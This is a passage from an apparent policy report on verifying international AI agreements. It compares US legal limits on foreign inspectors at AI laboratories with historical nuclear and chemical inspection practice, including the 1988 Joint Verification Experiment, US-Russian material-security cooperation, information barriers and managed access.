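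The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) also bars the Secretary of Energy from letting the IAEA inspect a weapons laboratory before certifying to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. The IAEA's exemption from the nationality rule therefore does not give its inspectors access to weapon secrets.

None of these site rules covers an ordinary frontier laboratory. A government data centre of the kind Nevo proposes could fall under the 2025 ban if officials built it on the grounds of a weapons laboratory and used it for weapons work. A commercial data centre on the same land might not, because the ban applies only to facilities that directly support the nuclear weapons administration.

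### One inspector, four laboratories

A Chinese inspector who wants to count chips, read job logs and examine some training code at an American frontier laboratory needs a visa, which the State Department can refuse. If she gets one, her access depends on which laws cover the laboratory.

| The laboratory | Who can admit her | Is an executive decision enough? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) An ordinary company | Its managers | She needs no waiver |
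| (b) A company under export controls | Its managers, with a Commerce Department licence for controlled technology | Yes |
| (c) A cleared contractor | Its managers for unclassified areas; the responsible government agency for classified information | Usually |
| (d) A laboratory under a law like the Atomic Energy Act | The President, through an agreement that goes to Congress | No, unless the law contains a waiver |

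In case (a), the managers can show her almost anything, subject to their contracts with customers and the ordinary export rules on items such as advanced chip designs. They can also refuse. Even if the United States had promised China an inspection, the President would have no clear power to force the company to let inspectors in, and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches would help the company resist. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets officials seek a warrant if a company turns inspectors away. An AI agreement would probably need a similar law.

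In case (b), she can probably count chips without a licence, since a count reveals no technology. She would probably need one to see the training code, and whether she needs one for the job logs depends on how much they reveal about the laboratory's methods. The Commerce Department could license the whole visit on conditions, for example that she sees only named files and keeps no copies. If it had restricted the company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, it could also change the letter. But a later administration could cancel the licence without asking Congress, and China would know that when it signed.

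In case (c), if the company does the classified work in a separate building, the managers can take her through the rest of the site under escort, with the same export licence as in case (b). If the training records are classified, the managers have no authority to show them to her. The agency responsible for the information would have to approve its release to the Chinese government, which the 2009 White House order permits at the President's direction. The President might also declassify a few figures for her, such as the total computation used. If the managers let her see the records without approval, the company could lose its clearance and the managers could face prosecution.

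In case (d), much depends on which version of the Atomic Energy Act Congress copied. Under a law like the 1946 Act, nobody could share the protected information with the inspector until Congress passed another law. Under a law like today's, the President could negotiate an agreement for cooperation that covered verification, and Congress would have 60 days to block it. If Congress also copied the 2025 visitor ban, she would need a waiver from the Secretary to enter the building. The Secretary could grant one only for a visit that revealed nothing classified, so she still couldn't read the records. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate could in principle override an earlier law, although the United States usually passes separate legislation to carry out such treaties.

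How Congress defined the secret would matter as much as the waiver. If it protected "all data" on training advanced AI, as the Atomic Energy Act does for atomic weapons, the number of chips in the hall would be born secret along with the training code. If it protected only model weights and algorithmic secrets, the inspector could count the chips and probably read most of the logs without an agreement for cooperation.

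## How did American and Russian weapons laboratories open to each other?

On 17 August 1988, Viktor Mikhailov, the scientific leader of a Soviet delegation, sat in the control room of the Nevada Test Site and watched the Americans count down to a nuclear explosion. At the time, the Atomic Energy Act was in force, and the Soviet Union was the main enemy the American arsenal was meant to deter. Four weeks later, American scientists watched a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan. Within six years, American weapons laboratories were paying Russian institutes to put locks and alarms around bomb-grade uranium and plutonium.

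### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments arranged the explosions, known together as the Joint Verification Experiment, to rescue the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of conventional explosive. The treaty did not specify how either side would check the other, and the US Senate had not approved it. Each country estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves that reached instruments thousands of kilometres away. By the mid-1980s about 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among Los Alamos staff published in *Los Alamos Science*.

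The United States wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site with a system called CORRTEX, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic methods. In December 1987 they agreed to allow both, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. Each side would explode a device of 100 to 150 kilotons and let the other measure it. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said in a statement that it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as a routine method (Reagan Library, 1988).

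James Magruder, the official in charge of the Nevada test, explains how CORRTEX works in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with James Magruder* (2007). The visitors lower an electrical cable into a narrow hole beside the shaft that holds the bomb. Instruments at the surface send pulses down the cable and calculate its length from the time each echo takes to return. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it from below. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so scientists can calculate the explosive power, or yield, from how quickly the cable shortens.

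A cable too close to the bomb would also have picked up information about its design. Soviet negotiators worried about this from the beginning, and the two sides' scientists debated it at length in Geneva. Magruder remembered the cable being about 10 metres from the shaft. Troy Wade, then the Energy Department's most senior weapons official, gave the distance from memory as 30 metres in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007). Both men were speaking 16 years after the event. Engineers also evaluated an "anti-intrusion device", which is listed among the experiment's records at the National Archives and was presumably meant to stop the instruments from recording more than the two sides had agreed.

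Visitors had to bring two complete sets of equipment, and the host inspected both and chose which one the visitors would use. Wade traced the idea to a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which let the host take every box apart. A team that hid a spying device in one set could not know whether the host would choose it, and hiding one in each set gave the host two chances to find a device. A similar rule might help with an inspector's sensor in an SL5 laboratory, because the host could dismantle one of two identical sensors and let the inspector use the other.

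The visitors could not attach any instrument to the other side's bomb. Nick Aquilina, who managed the Nevada operation, recalled in Strategic Study India's *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014) that each site admitted at most 45 foreign visitors at a time. That limit made it hard to assemble teams with the right mix of drillers, riggers and scientists.

Drilling problems nearly ended the experiment. The cable hole had to be straight and parallel to the bomb shaft, and Soviet engineers said they could not drill such a hole in the granite at their site near Semipalatinsk. The Americans insisted that they try, and the hole came out crooked. American officials then offered to have an American crew drill it. Wade expected Moscow to refuse because the crew would be using its own machinery inside a secret test site, but Moscow agreed.

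The American rig weighed about 50 tonnes, according to *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, a collection of captioned photographs from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Wade recalled that about five of the air force's largest transport planes carried the drilling equipment, stopping in Helsinki to pick up Soviet pilots and navigators. He said the hole cost about $12 million, including the flights.

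Both sides kept their visitors under control. During a first visit in January 1988, the Soviets posted armed guards around the Americans' hotel at Semipalatinsk and did not let the visitors go beyond its immediate surroundings. They did show the Americans a drill rig, a canister for a nuclear device and the command post. In Nevada, Magruder said, the Americans protected their secrets partly with measures the Soviet visitors never noticed. The two sides met every day to deal with complaints and plan the next day's work. The Americans replaced their first representative at these meetings with a man who knew the whole site and was better at saying no.

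The Soviets suspected that the Americans were setting them up to fail. At home they kept their instruments a kilometre or two from the explosion, but in Nevada their trailer stood beside the American ones, much closer to the blast. The Americans had fitted the Soviet trailer with protection against the shock, and Mikhailov's first remark after the explosion was that the trailer was still there.

After the second test, the White House declared CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive in another statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The two countries agreed on verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. Magruder recalled that the rules allowed on-site measurement of tests above 35 kilotons. Soviet teams used this right at one or two American tests and declined it at others. The Americans never used it because the Soviets conducted no more tests of that size.

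The experiment was much easier than an inspection meant to catch cheating. Everyone knew where and when the explosions would take place, and each host wanted its visitors' instruments to work. The visitors needed one number and did not have to search for anything hidden.

### The directors' visits and the joint physics

Some American and Soviet weapons physicists already knew one another's work from papers on shock waves and high pressures, which both sides had been publishing since the late 1950s. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii, a Soviet physicist, were both trying to produce extremely strong magnetic fields with explosives. In their devices, an explosion crushes a metal tube with a magnetic field inside it, which squeezes the field into a smaller area and strengthens it. Ideally, halving the tube's radius makes the field four times as strong. The Americans hoped to use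 such fields for controlled nuclear fusion.

Soviet secrecy kept Fowler and Pavlovskii from meeting for 17 years. Pavlovskii submitted papers to a conference in 1965 but could not attend, and his colleagues claimed to work at a civilian institute in Moscow. The two men first met in Siberia in 1982. At a conference the next year, Pavlovskii asked an American speaker such awkward questions that Fowler interrupted. Fowler admitted that Los Alamos had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators from his publications, and Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't ordered one.

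In 1989 Fowler learned that Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, the secret city, now called Sarov, where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. That June Pavlovskii proposed a joint research programme in a letter to Fowler. Pavlovskii's colleague Vladimir Chernyshev suggested to other Americans that Arzamas-16 could supply a generator and Los Alamos the apparatus it would power. Fowler took the letter home but, he told the round table, "there was no way to respond".

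The collapse of the Soviet Union gave American and Russian weapons laboratories an opportunity to open to each other. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos at the time, recalls in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (Physics Today, 2011) that Energy Secretary James Watkins met the American laboratory directors on 16 December 1991. Watkins passed on President Bush's worries about the security of Soviet nuclear sites and about weapons scientists taking their skills abroad. Hecker proposed that the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visit each other, and Watkins agreed at once.

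In February 1992, Vladimir Belugin, the director at Sarov, and Vladimir Nechai, the director at Snezhinsk in the Urals, visited Livermore and Los Alamos, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*. Later that month, Hecker and John Nuckolls of Livermore flew to the two Russian cities, each with two senior scientists. Yuli Khariton, the 88-year-old physicist who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, met them at the Sarov airfield and told them, "I have been waiting 40 years for this." At a banquet that night, he explained how his country had got the bomb, including the role of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for Moscow at Los Alamos.

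Los Alamos and Sarov began joint projects in basic science almost immediately. Most of the work used the explosive generators that Fowler and Pavlovskii had studied. This was a sensible place to start because both sides had already published much of the physics, and the Russians had very powerful generators while the Americans had ideas for using them. Scientists could visit one another and run experiments without asking to see a warhead or open a plutonium vault. The Los Alamos staff at the round table believed that the trust they gained made the later work on nuclear material possible.

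### Contracts for locks and alarms

Russia had inherited the Soviet nuclear complex but could not afford to run it. Guards often went unpaid, and Hecker says their guns were not always loaded. Soviet security had relied heavily on watching workers and punishing them severely, and this system weakened as the state did. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) estimates that 603 metric tons of nuclear material in Russia were at risk of theft, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. One or two people could carry some of it away in portable containers.

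Congress was already paying to destroy Soviet weapons under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Russia accepted help transporting its warheads but at first declined help guarding loose uranium and plutonium. The Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) told the Americans it had the situation under control. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials* reports that Minatom signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 1993, but that little came of it.

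The American weapons laboratories then offered to work directly with the Russian institutes. Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, provided the first money in April 1994, and Hecker signed contracts with three institutes in June. Scientists on each side had to persuade their own government that the work would not endanger secrets at sensitive sites. Russians who worked with those secrets were therefore the most convincing advocates of admitting the Americans.

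Under such a contract, an American laboratory worked with a particular Russian site. Specialists from both countries first worked out how someone might steal the material. They then designed a security system together and installed it, and the Energy Department paid for it. The most urgent measures were simple: bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and locks, sealing containers, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised inventories came later.

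The laboratories enlisted civilian institutes for early, rapid improvements. Civilian research reactors may use bomb-grade uranium, but their buildings do not normally contain bomb designs, so Americans could examine the storerooms without learning how Russian warheads worked. The programme also brought Russian scientists and officials to American sites, including the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, to see how the Americans guarded and counted their own material.

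In 1995 the Energy Department set up a formal programme for civilian institutes, naval fuel stores and the weapons complex. It expected to spend $400 million in Russia and other former Soviet states by 2002. By the end of September 2000 it had spent $557.9 million in Russia alone and expected a total of $2.2 billion by 2020. The estimate rose partly because the number of buildings needing work had tripled, and partly because the Russian economy collapsed in August 1998, which left many sites unable to maintain the new equipment. Ten American national laboratories took part, and by Hecker's count hundreds of their staff worked in Russia over 17 years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) puts the programme's spending since fiscal 1993 at about $1.3 billion, including work in other countries.

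At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the Americans paid for one-ton interlocking concrete blocks to cover trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container got a bar code and a seal that would show if anyone had tried to open it. At naval bases near Murmansk and Vladivostok, the programme helped the Russian navy move tens of tons of reactor fuel from poorly protected stores into secure buildings, and supplied the guards with bulletproof vests and radios.

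By February 2001 the programme had installed complete or partial systems in 115 buildings, which held 192 tons of material, or 32% of the total at risk. Russia let GAO's auditors into nine sites, where they found that the systems were reducing the danger but some staff were not using them properly. At one site the gate to the main store was open and unguarded. At another the auditors set off the metal detectors as they entered and the guards did nothing. A third site had received heavy containers to bolt to the floor, but some were empty and the material was still in the old containers.

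### The buildings that stayed closed

American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings on the Energy Department's list.

| Buildings in Russia, February 2001 | Total | Open to American teams | Closed to them | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites | 89 | 78 | 11 | 12% |
| Naval fuel sites | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| Weapons complex | 127 | 34 | 93 | 73% |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 104 | 41% |

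The weapons complex here includes assembly plants and other sites in Russia's closed nuclear cities, as well as the design laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk. Minatom defended the restrictions by citing national security and the Russian law on state secrets.

The Russian navy admitted the Americans to every building on the list. Access evidently depended less on whether a site was military than on what secrets it held. The naval buildings held reactor fuel, whereas buildings in the weapons complex could reveal how Russia made its warheads. The navy was also separate from Minatom and may have wanted the help more.

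The Americans wanted to enter the sites because they needed to identify the material, design protection for it, check that workers had installed the equipment correctly, and make sure that staff used the equipment as intended. At some sites, they were allowed to see only the outer fence.

At Sarov, the American team gave Russian staff equipment to install in buildings the team could not enter, and the programme's expert reviewers judged that the risk of theft remained high. At Tomsk-7, another closed site, the team did not verify what it was protecting and installed its systems around material of little use for making a bomb. At Elektrostal, which made fuel for the navy, the Americans could work only on uranium not enriched enough for a weapon, so the department stopped signing new contracts there. GAO's figures imply that work had begun in at least 44 weapons-complex buildings that no American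 team could enter.

In September 1999 the department suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. The next month the US Congress imposed its moratorium on laboratory visitors from sensitive countries, which included Russia. Russian officials could fairly complain that Washington wanted its experts inside secret buildings at Sarov while keeping Russian scientists out of much less sensitive rooms at Los Alamos. Even before the moratorium, Russians had visited American storage sites to observe and learn, while Americans visited Russian ones to decide what needed fixing. The arrangement existed because the American side was paying, but it probably still irritated the Russians.

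The department still preferred entry, but in January 2000 it issued compromise guidance that allowed substitutes if both the department and the site agreed to them. These could include photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, a visit by a single member of the American team, and a written certificate from the site's director. The contract would specify the evidence, and the department would pay only after receiving it. GAO found that the department was trying this approach at Sarov and Snezhinsk but had not yet reached an agreement with either.

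Photographs can show a vault's new door but not its contents, so the certificate depends on the director's honesty. The Americans could tolerate this risk because a director who lied would mainly leave his own plutonium unprotected, and they would lose some money. In an arms agreement, the same false certificate could hide a violation, so an inspector would have much less reason to accept it.

Minatom and the Energy Department had also drafted a broader access agreement by February 2001. The department expected it to open more buildings, though perhaps not the most sensitive ones. The agreement was in place later that year, and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham then planned to secure all of Russia's nuclear material by 2008, according to Fox News' *Russia's Nukes May Be Vulnerable*. In a 2003 audit, the GAO considered the department unlikely to meet that date. The department had finished work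 in only 14 of 133 buildings in the weapons complex, while 85 of 110 buildings holding naval material had better security.

The 2003 audit also found that lack of access had changed how the department spent its money. GAO reported that most of the previous two years' spending had gone to work such as maintaining earlier equipment and drafting Russian regulations. This work was useful, but it did not secure any more buildings. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* adds that Russia had failed to pay for the upkeep of American equipment, and that the department planned to spend another $171 million on that upkeep.

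By 2007 the two governments had a joint plan for 20 sites. The plan left out two others that, according to GAO, contained "vast amounts" of nuclear material and remained closed to the Americans. Yet the Energy and Defense Departments reported that they had improved security at 62 sites where Russia kept complete warheads, with 35 more to follow by the end of 2008. A warhead is more dangerous than the material inside it, but much of the security around a warhead store is in its fences, gates and guardhouses, which foreigners can presumably improve without seeing a warhead.

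### Decline and the break in 2014

The laboratories' cooperation went beyond guarding material. After the two countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, President Clinton let American weapons scientists discuss with the Russians how each side would keep its arsenal safe and reliable without testing. At one meeting around 1999, Sarov's director, Rady Ilkaev, praised the American programme and lamented that Russia could not afford similar computers and facilities. The laboratories also studied ways to measure warheads without revealing their design.

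Americans and Russians also practised inspections together. In October 1998, they met in Snezhinsk to work through inspections under the test ban treaty on paper. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes how the participants tested the way an inspection team would work and looked for ambiguities in the treaty. Working on paper was safer than touring the nearby laboratory, and unclear rules are much easier to fix before a real inspection begins.

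Cooperation shrank during the 2000s. Writing in 2011, Hecker blamed growing bureaucracy, Russia's financial recovery, and the Russian security services, which had cut back the access Americans had in the 1990s. He thought a new agreement on civilian nuclear power offered a chance to revive cooperation.

That hope lasted three years, until Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Both governments then cut back their contacts, and most of the joint work was over by the end of the year. According to HSToday's summary of a later GAO review, Russian sites had by then become better at maintaining their own security systems, but American officials still had concerns. Those officials have learned little about particular sites since then because their staff can no longer visit. In 2001 GAO had recommended a system for monitoring the equipment over the long term, but that would also have needed Russia's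 cooperation.

### Why did it work?

Hecker edited the main history of the cooperation, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection of accounts by Russian and American participants. Its title suggests that a common danger left them little choice. The Arms Control Association's review, *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, also stresses the danger, along with the officials who risked their jobs and the scientists who set aside decades of enmity. People who spent years on a project are likely to remember it warmly, so their explanations need checking against what Russia opened.

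Both sides took the danger of theft seriously. Russian scientists raised it themselves at a meeting in Moscow in 1992, according to CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*. This fear helps explain why the two countries began to cooperate, but not which buildings they opened. Minatom turned down government help when its guards were going unpaid, and hundreds of tons of poorly protected material lay in the buildings that stayed closed.

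Russia's need for money explains more of the opening, though American payments bought access to places that Russia was already fairly willing to show. On some visits to the closed cities, Hecker found that his colleagues had not been paid for three to six months and were living on credit from the grocery stores. An American contract could keep an institute going, and Russia became less welcoming once it could pay its own staff. But Pavlovskii had offered to cooperate in 1989, before the Soviet collapse, and most of the weapons complex stayed closed even after the financial crash of August 1998, when Russia badly needed money.

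The Energy Department wanted Russian sites to give up bomb-grade uranium so that another institute could dilute it. But officials at that institute told GAO that sites were keeping their uranium because they expected to get more American money that way.

Hecker gives much of the credit to trust and friendship among the scientists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the main result of the 1988 experiment was getting to know American nuclear physicists. Such friendships helped once governments allowed cooperation, since each side had people who could vouch for the other. But they could not start that cooperation, as Pavlovskii's unanswered letter to Fowler shows, and they did not stop the Russian security services from restricting access later.

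The respect also depended on the two sides being roughly equal. Hecker considered scientific work with China's weapons laboratories riskier because they were less advanced and could learn more from the Americans. Two frontier AI laboratories at a similar level might likewise have less to fear from each other than a leader and a follower.

It is harder to judge how much reciprocity mattered. The 1988 experiment and the directors' visits were almost perfectly reciprocal and went well, while the programme to secure nuclear material was one-sided and ran into trouble. That programme also required far more from Russia, including repeated entry to hundreds of buildings, so the imbalance may not have been the main cause. Equal access to Los Alamos would have removed one Russian grievance, but Russia would still have had just as much to protect at Sarov.

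It probably helped that the Americans were not looking for treaty violations. A treaty inspector who finds something wrong may start a diplomatic crisis, so the host has a strong reason to keep her away from anything doubtful. When the Americans found a broken alarm, it was repaired and the Russian site became more secure. Minatom still worried about what the Americans would learn inside a building, even when they had come to make repairs.

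Russia's need for money came entirely from its weakness, and the fear of theft came largely from it. Mutual respect, reciprocity and a purpose other than catching cheats did not depend on that weakness, since all three were present in 1988, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower and could have refused. That year's Joint Verification Experiment is therefore a better guide to what the United States and China might accept than the larger programme of the 1990s, because neither country needs the other's money to pay its guards.

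This precedent is a less encouraging guide, because the visitors in 1988 saw so little. A request to measure a declared data centre's power use on an agreed day would be comparable to what was allowed then. Searching a frontier laboratory for undeclared training runs would require the kind of access that Russia refused at Sarov even when the country was poor.

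## How have inspectors checked things they were not allowed to see?

Russia kept the Americans out of most of its weapons complex because anyone who saw inside could learn how Russian warheads worked. Agreements to dismantle warheads raise the same problem, because an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a real weapon without looking inside. Governments have tried putting a machine between the inspector and the object, covering the secrets before letting her into the building, and keeping her outside to watch what leaves.

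### Measuring a warhead part through a barrier

The United States and Russia first considered sharing some of their secrets. In September 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed figures on their stocks of warheads and nuclear material. Some of the figures were classified, so the United States proposed an agreement to protect them, which Congress had just made possible by amending the Atomic Energy Act. Russia broke off the talks in late 1995, and they never resumed.

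The two governments then looked for ways to check a classified object without exchanging classified data. In 1996 they and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer wanted for weapons. Shea (2001), who ran the agency's office for the project, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that waiting until the owners had turned the material into forms that revealed nothing classified could take decades.

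IAEA inspectors normally measure nuclear material precisely and take samples of it. The three parties concluded that every available method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on an information barrier that would compare each measurement with an unclassified reference value and show only whether it was above or below that value. Specialists call a property checked this way an attribute.

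Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, explains how scientists at Los Alamos chose attributes for a demonstration to Russian officials. A useful attribute has to separate the objects an agreement covers from those it doesn't, and it has to be testable with an instrument in a reasonable time. Negotiators must also be able to discuss it, so its existence can't be secret. The measurement should collect as little other information as possible.

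At the demonstration on 16 August 2000, the machine tested a real pit (the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon) for six attributes.

| Attribute | Green light if | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma rays appear at three energies typical of plutonium | A plutonium pit must contain some |
| Isotope ratio | There is less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 | Plutonium from power reactors has a ratio of about 0.25 |
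| Mass | There are at least 500 grams | Excludes small samples |
| Absence of oxide | The neutron and gamma signs of oxide do not both appear | Pits are metal |
| Age | The plutonium dates from before 1 January 1997 | Another agreement keeps newer plutonium out of weapons |
| Symmetry | None of eight groups of detectors differs from the average by more than 15% | Scrap and powder have no fixed shape |

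The scientists had to set these thresholds without revealing other secrets. The United States had published its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treated its own as sensitive, so the scientists chose a ratio of 0.1, which did not refer to either definition. They could set the mass threshold at 500 grams because American officials had already declassified the fact that every American plutonium pit contains at least that much.

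The scientists also had trouble with the physics. No radiation measurement can prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the machine looked for signs of oxide instead. One of those signs, a gamma ray that physicists had attributed to oxygen, turned out to come from nitrogen as well. The scientists had hoped to detect gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but gave up when their instruments could not find it reliably even in pieces known to contain it.

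The isotope ratio is an example of how the machine turned a reading into a light. Isotopes are versions of an element with different atomic weights, and each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. The machine examined only energies between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts, so that a leak would expose less secret information. In that range, plutonium-239 produces a peak near 646 kiloelectronvolts and plutonium-240 produces one near 642.

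Suppose the detector counts 10,000 gamma rays in the plutonium-239 peak and 1,800 in the plutonium-240 peak, a ratio of 0.18. Gram for gram, plutonium-240 emits about three times as many gamma rays at its peak, so the computer divides by three and gets 0.06. Because this is below 0.1, the light turns green. The inspector sees the light but not the 0.06.

Because the peaks are weak, a reading taken in the time available could be wrong by about 10%. Johnson thought this hardly mattered, because American weapons-grade plutonium and reactor plutonium both lie far from the 0.1 threshold. In the example, an error of that size would give a reading between 0.054 and 0.066, which would still pass. If the threshold had been 0.065, the machine would sometimes have rejected genuine weapon material. Raising a threshold reduces such mistakes but makes it easier for the wrong material to pass, and Johnson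 left the choice of threshold to the negotiators.

The threshold has to stay fixed, or the light will reveal too much. An inspector who could ask about 500 grams, then 1,000, then 2,000 would soon have a good estimate of the mass. Both sides therefore have to agree on the questions before the first measurement.

The Russian visitors also needed a reason to trust the lights. MacArthur (1999) describes a machine with two modes. It showed only red and green lights when its access door was closed, but could also display the calculations when the door was open. The Americans first measured two unclassified objects in the open mode, a stack of plutonium metal plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, so that the visitors could check the calculations. Then they switched to the closed mode and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide for a second measurement, this time in the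 closed mode, to check that the machine's results were consistent. The Americans also showed that the machine shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and they let the visitors examine the equipment once it was off.

*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, an American account of the event, described it as a success because the pit passed the test for weapon-grade plutonium and no classified information leaked. MacArthur (2001) described the next step, a machine to check four attributes that would be built in Russia for a large plutonium store at Mayak. Shea reported the same year that the IAEA's model agreement was in its ninth draft.

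But the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), new administrations in both countries declared it a success and left it to each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, which neither did. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no treaty has made such measurements routine.

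### Who can trust the machine?

The two governments did not want to continue, and they also had not found a machine that both the host and the inspector could trust. Under the Trilateral Initiative, each machine had to be made in the country that would use it, and that country's security officials had to certify that it could not be used to spy. This reassured the host about leaks but gave the IAEA more reason to fear that someone had rigged the machine. According to Shea, the agency's most challenging task was authentication, the inspector's own check that a machine is genuine.

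The agency planned to test the machine on plutonium samples known to pass or fail each attribute. This would expose a machine that always showed green, but not necessarily one that worked correctly until an operator pressed a hidden switch. The 1988 rule, under which one side brought two sets of equipment and the other chose one, reduces that danger only until the chosen machine has measured something secret. After that, the host has good reason never to let the inspector open it.

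Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to design a device without giving the Norwegians any information about weapons. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a battery-powered box connected to a gamma-ray detector. It showed a green light if the declared radioactive material was present and a red one if it was not, then deleted the data. The partners built the box from ordinary electronic components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and take the old one away to examine. After a measurement, she could examine every module except the one she had most reason to distrust, which had processed the data.

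In June 2009 the two countries tried the device in a mock inspection in Norway. They exchanged roles, so Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb and Britain played the non-nuclear inspector. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches, went through a metal detector, and took notes on numbered pads that the hosts supplied and later read. Inside the secure area, the hosts made every measurement with their own equipment while the inspectors watched.

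The box identified the cobalt all four times, and both teams finished with high confidence. But they had agreed to assume, for the exercise, that the host's equipment was genuine and that the object was a bomb. The inspectors could follow a container from room to room, but none of their measurements could show that the item had come from a real weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. Documents with matching serial numbers help a little, although the host writes them.

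There were also simpler problems that a dishonest person on either side could have exploited. Covers over the workers' tools could have concealed a container for smuggling material out, and the inspectors couldn't seal tools that the workers needed. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The hosts had too few escorts, so inspectors could sometimes make measurements unsupervised.

A second exercise, in December 2010, was closer to a real inspection. This time the Norwegians inspected, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area unconnected with dismantling warheads. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, reports that the inspectors never received plans of the building or learned how the storage container was made. Without that information,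 they couldn't work out whether the host could fool the detector, and they left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

The two results suggest that the usefulness of an information barrier depends heavily on what the host reveals outside it. A green light means much more to an inspector who knows what is behind the wall and how the container is built. In 2009 the hosts were helpful and the inspectors felt confident, perhaps more confident than the evidence justified, because nobody had authenticated the equipment.

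The partners then tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level language and one in low-level code, to find out which would be easier for the other side to check. In 2015 they still called the device a research tool. They thought designing such a device jointly, from an agreed specification, could give both sides more confidence in it, but they had not found a complete solution.

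### Covering the secrets

Most of the precautions in these exercises were forms of managed access unrelated to the box. The Chemical Weapons Convention made managed access part of a treaty in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base or weapons laboratory, and the host has no right to refuse. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours if three-quarters of the council's members agree.

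The host can, however, negotiate where inspectors go and what they see. The convention sets deadlines to keep the host from refusing access by prolonging the negotiation.

| Stage of a challenge inspection | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The host learns where the inspectors want to go | At least 12 hours before they reach the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
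| The host proposes a different perimeter, if it rejects the requested one | 24 hours after they arrive |
| The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The host gives them access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends, unless both sides extend it | 84 hours after it begins |

A host that uses all the time available can therefore keep inspectors outside for about five days after learning of the visit, long enough to destroy documents or clean a laboratory. Removing large equipment would be riskier, because the inspectors can watch the exits and examine departing vehicles while the two sides argue about the perimeter.

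Once inspectors are inside, the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also limit them to a random sample of rooms. If they choose five out of 20 similar rooms and the host is hiding illegal work in one, they have a one in four chance of catching it. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. The host may also limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances or their traces are present. Such a test works much like an information barrier, because the inspector learns nothing about the other chemicals in the sample.

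A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in some other way. If it covers a machine, for instance, it might let them measure the cover to show that nothing underneath could be a chemical reactor. The convention also forbids hosts from using managed access to hide a violation, but inspectors cannot easily tell whether a cover is hiding one.

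American agencies rehearsed challenge inspections at military and weapons sites, where security officers could practise hiding unrelated secrets without seeming to obstruct the visitors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers a separate series of managed access exercises that American and British specialists held for nuclear arms control. A rehearsal can show that a site can protect its secrets, but it is much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the people playing the hosts usually have no real violation to hide.

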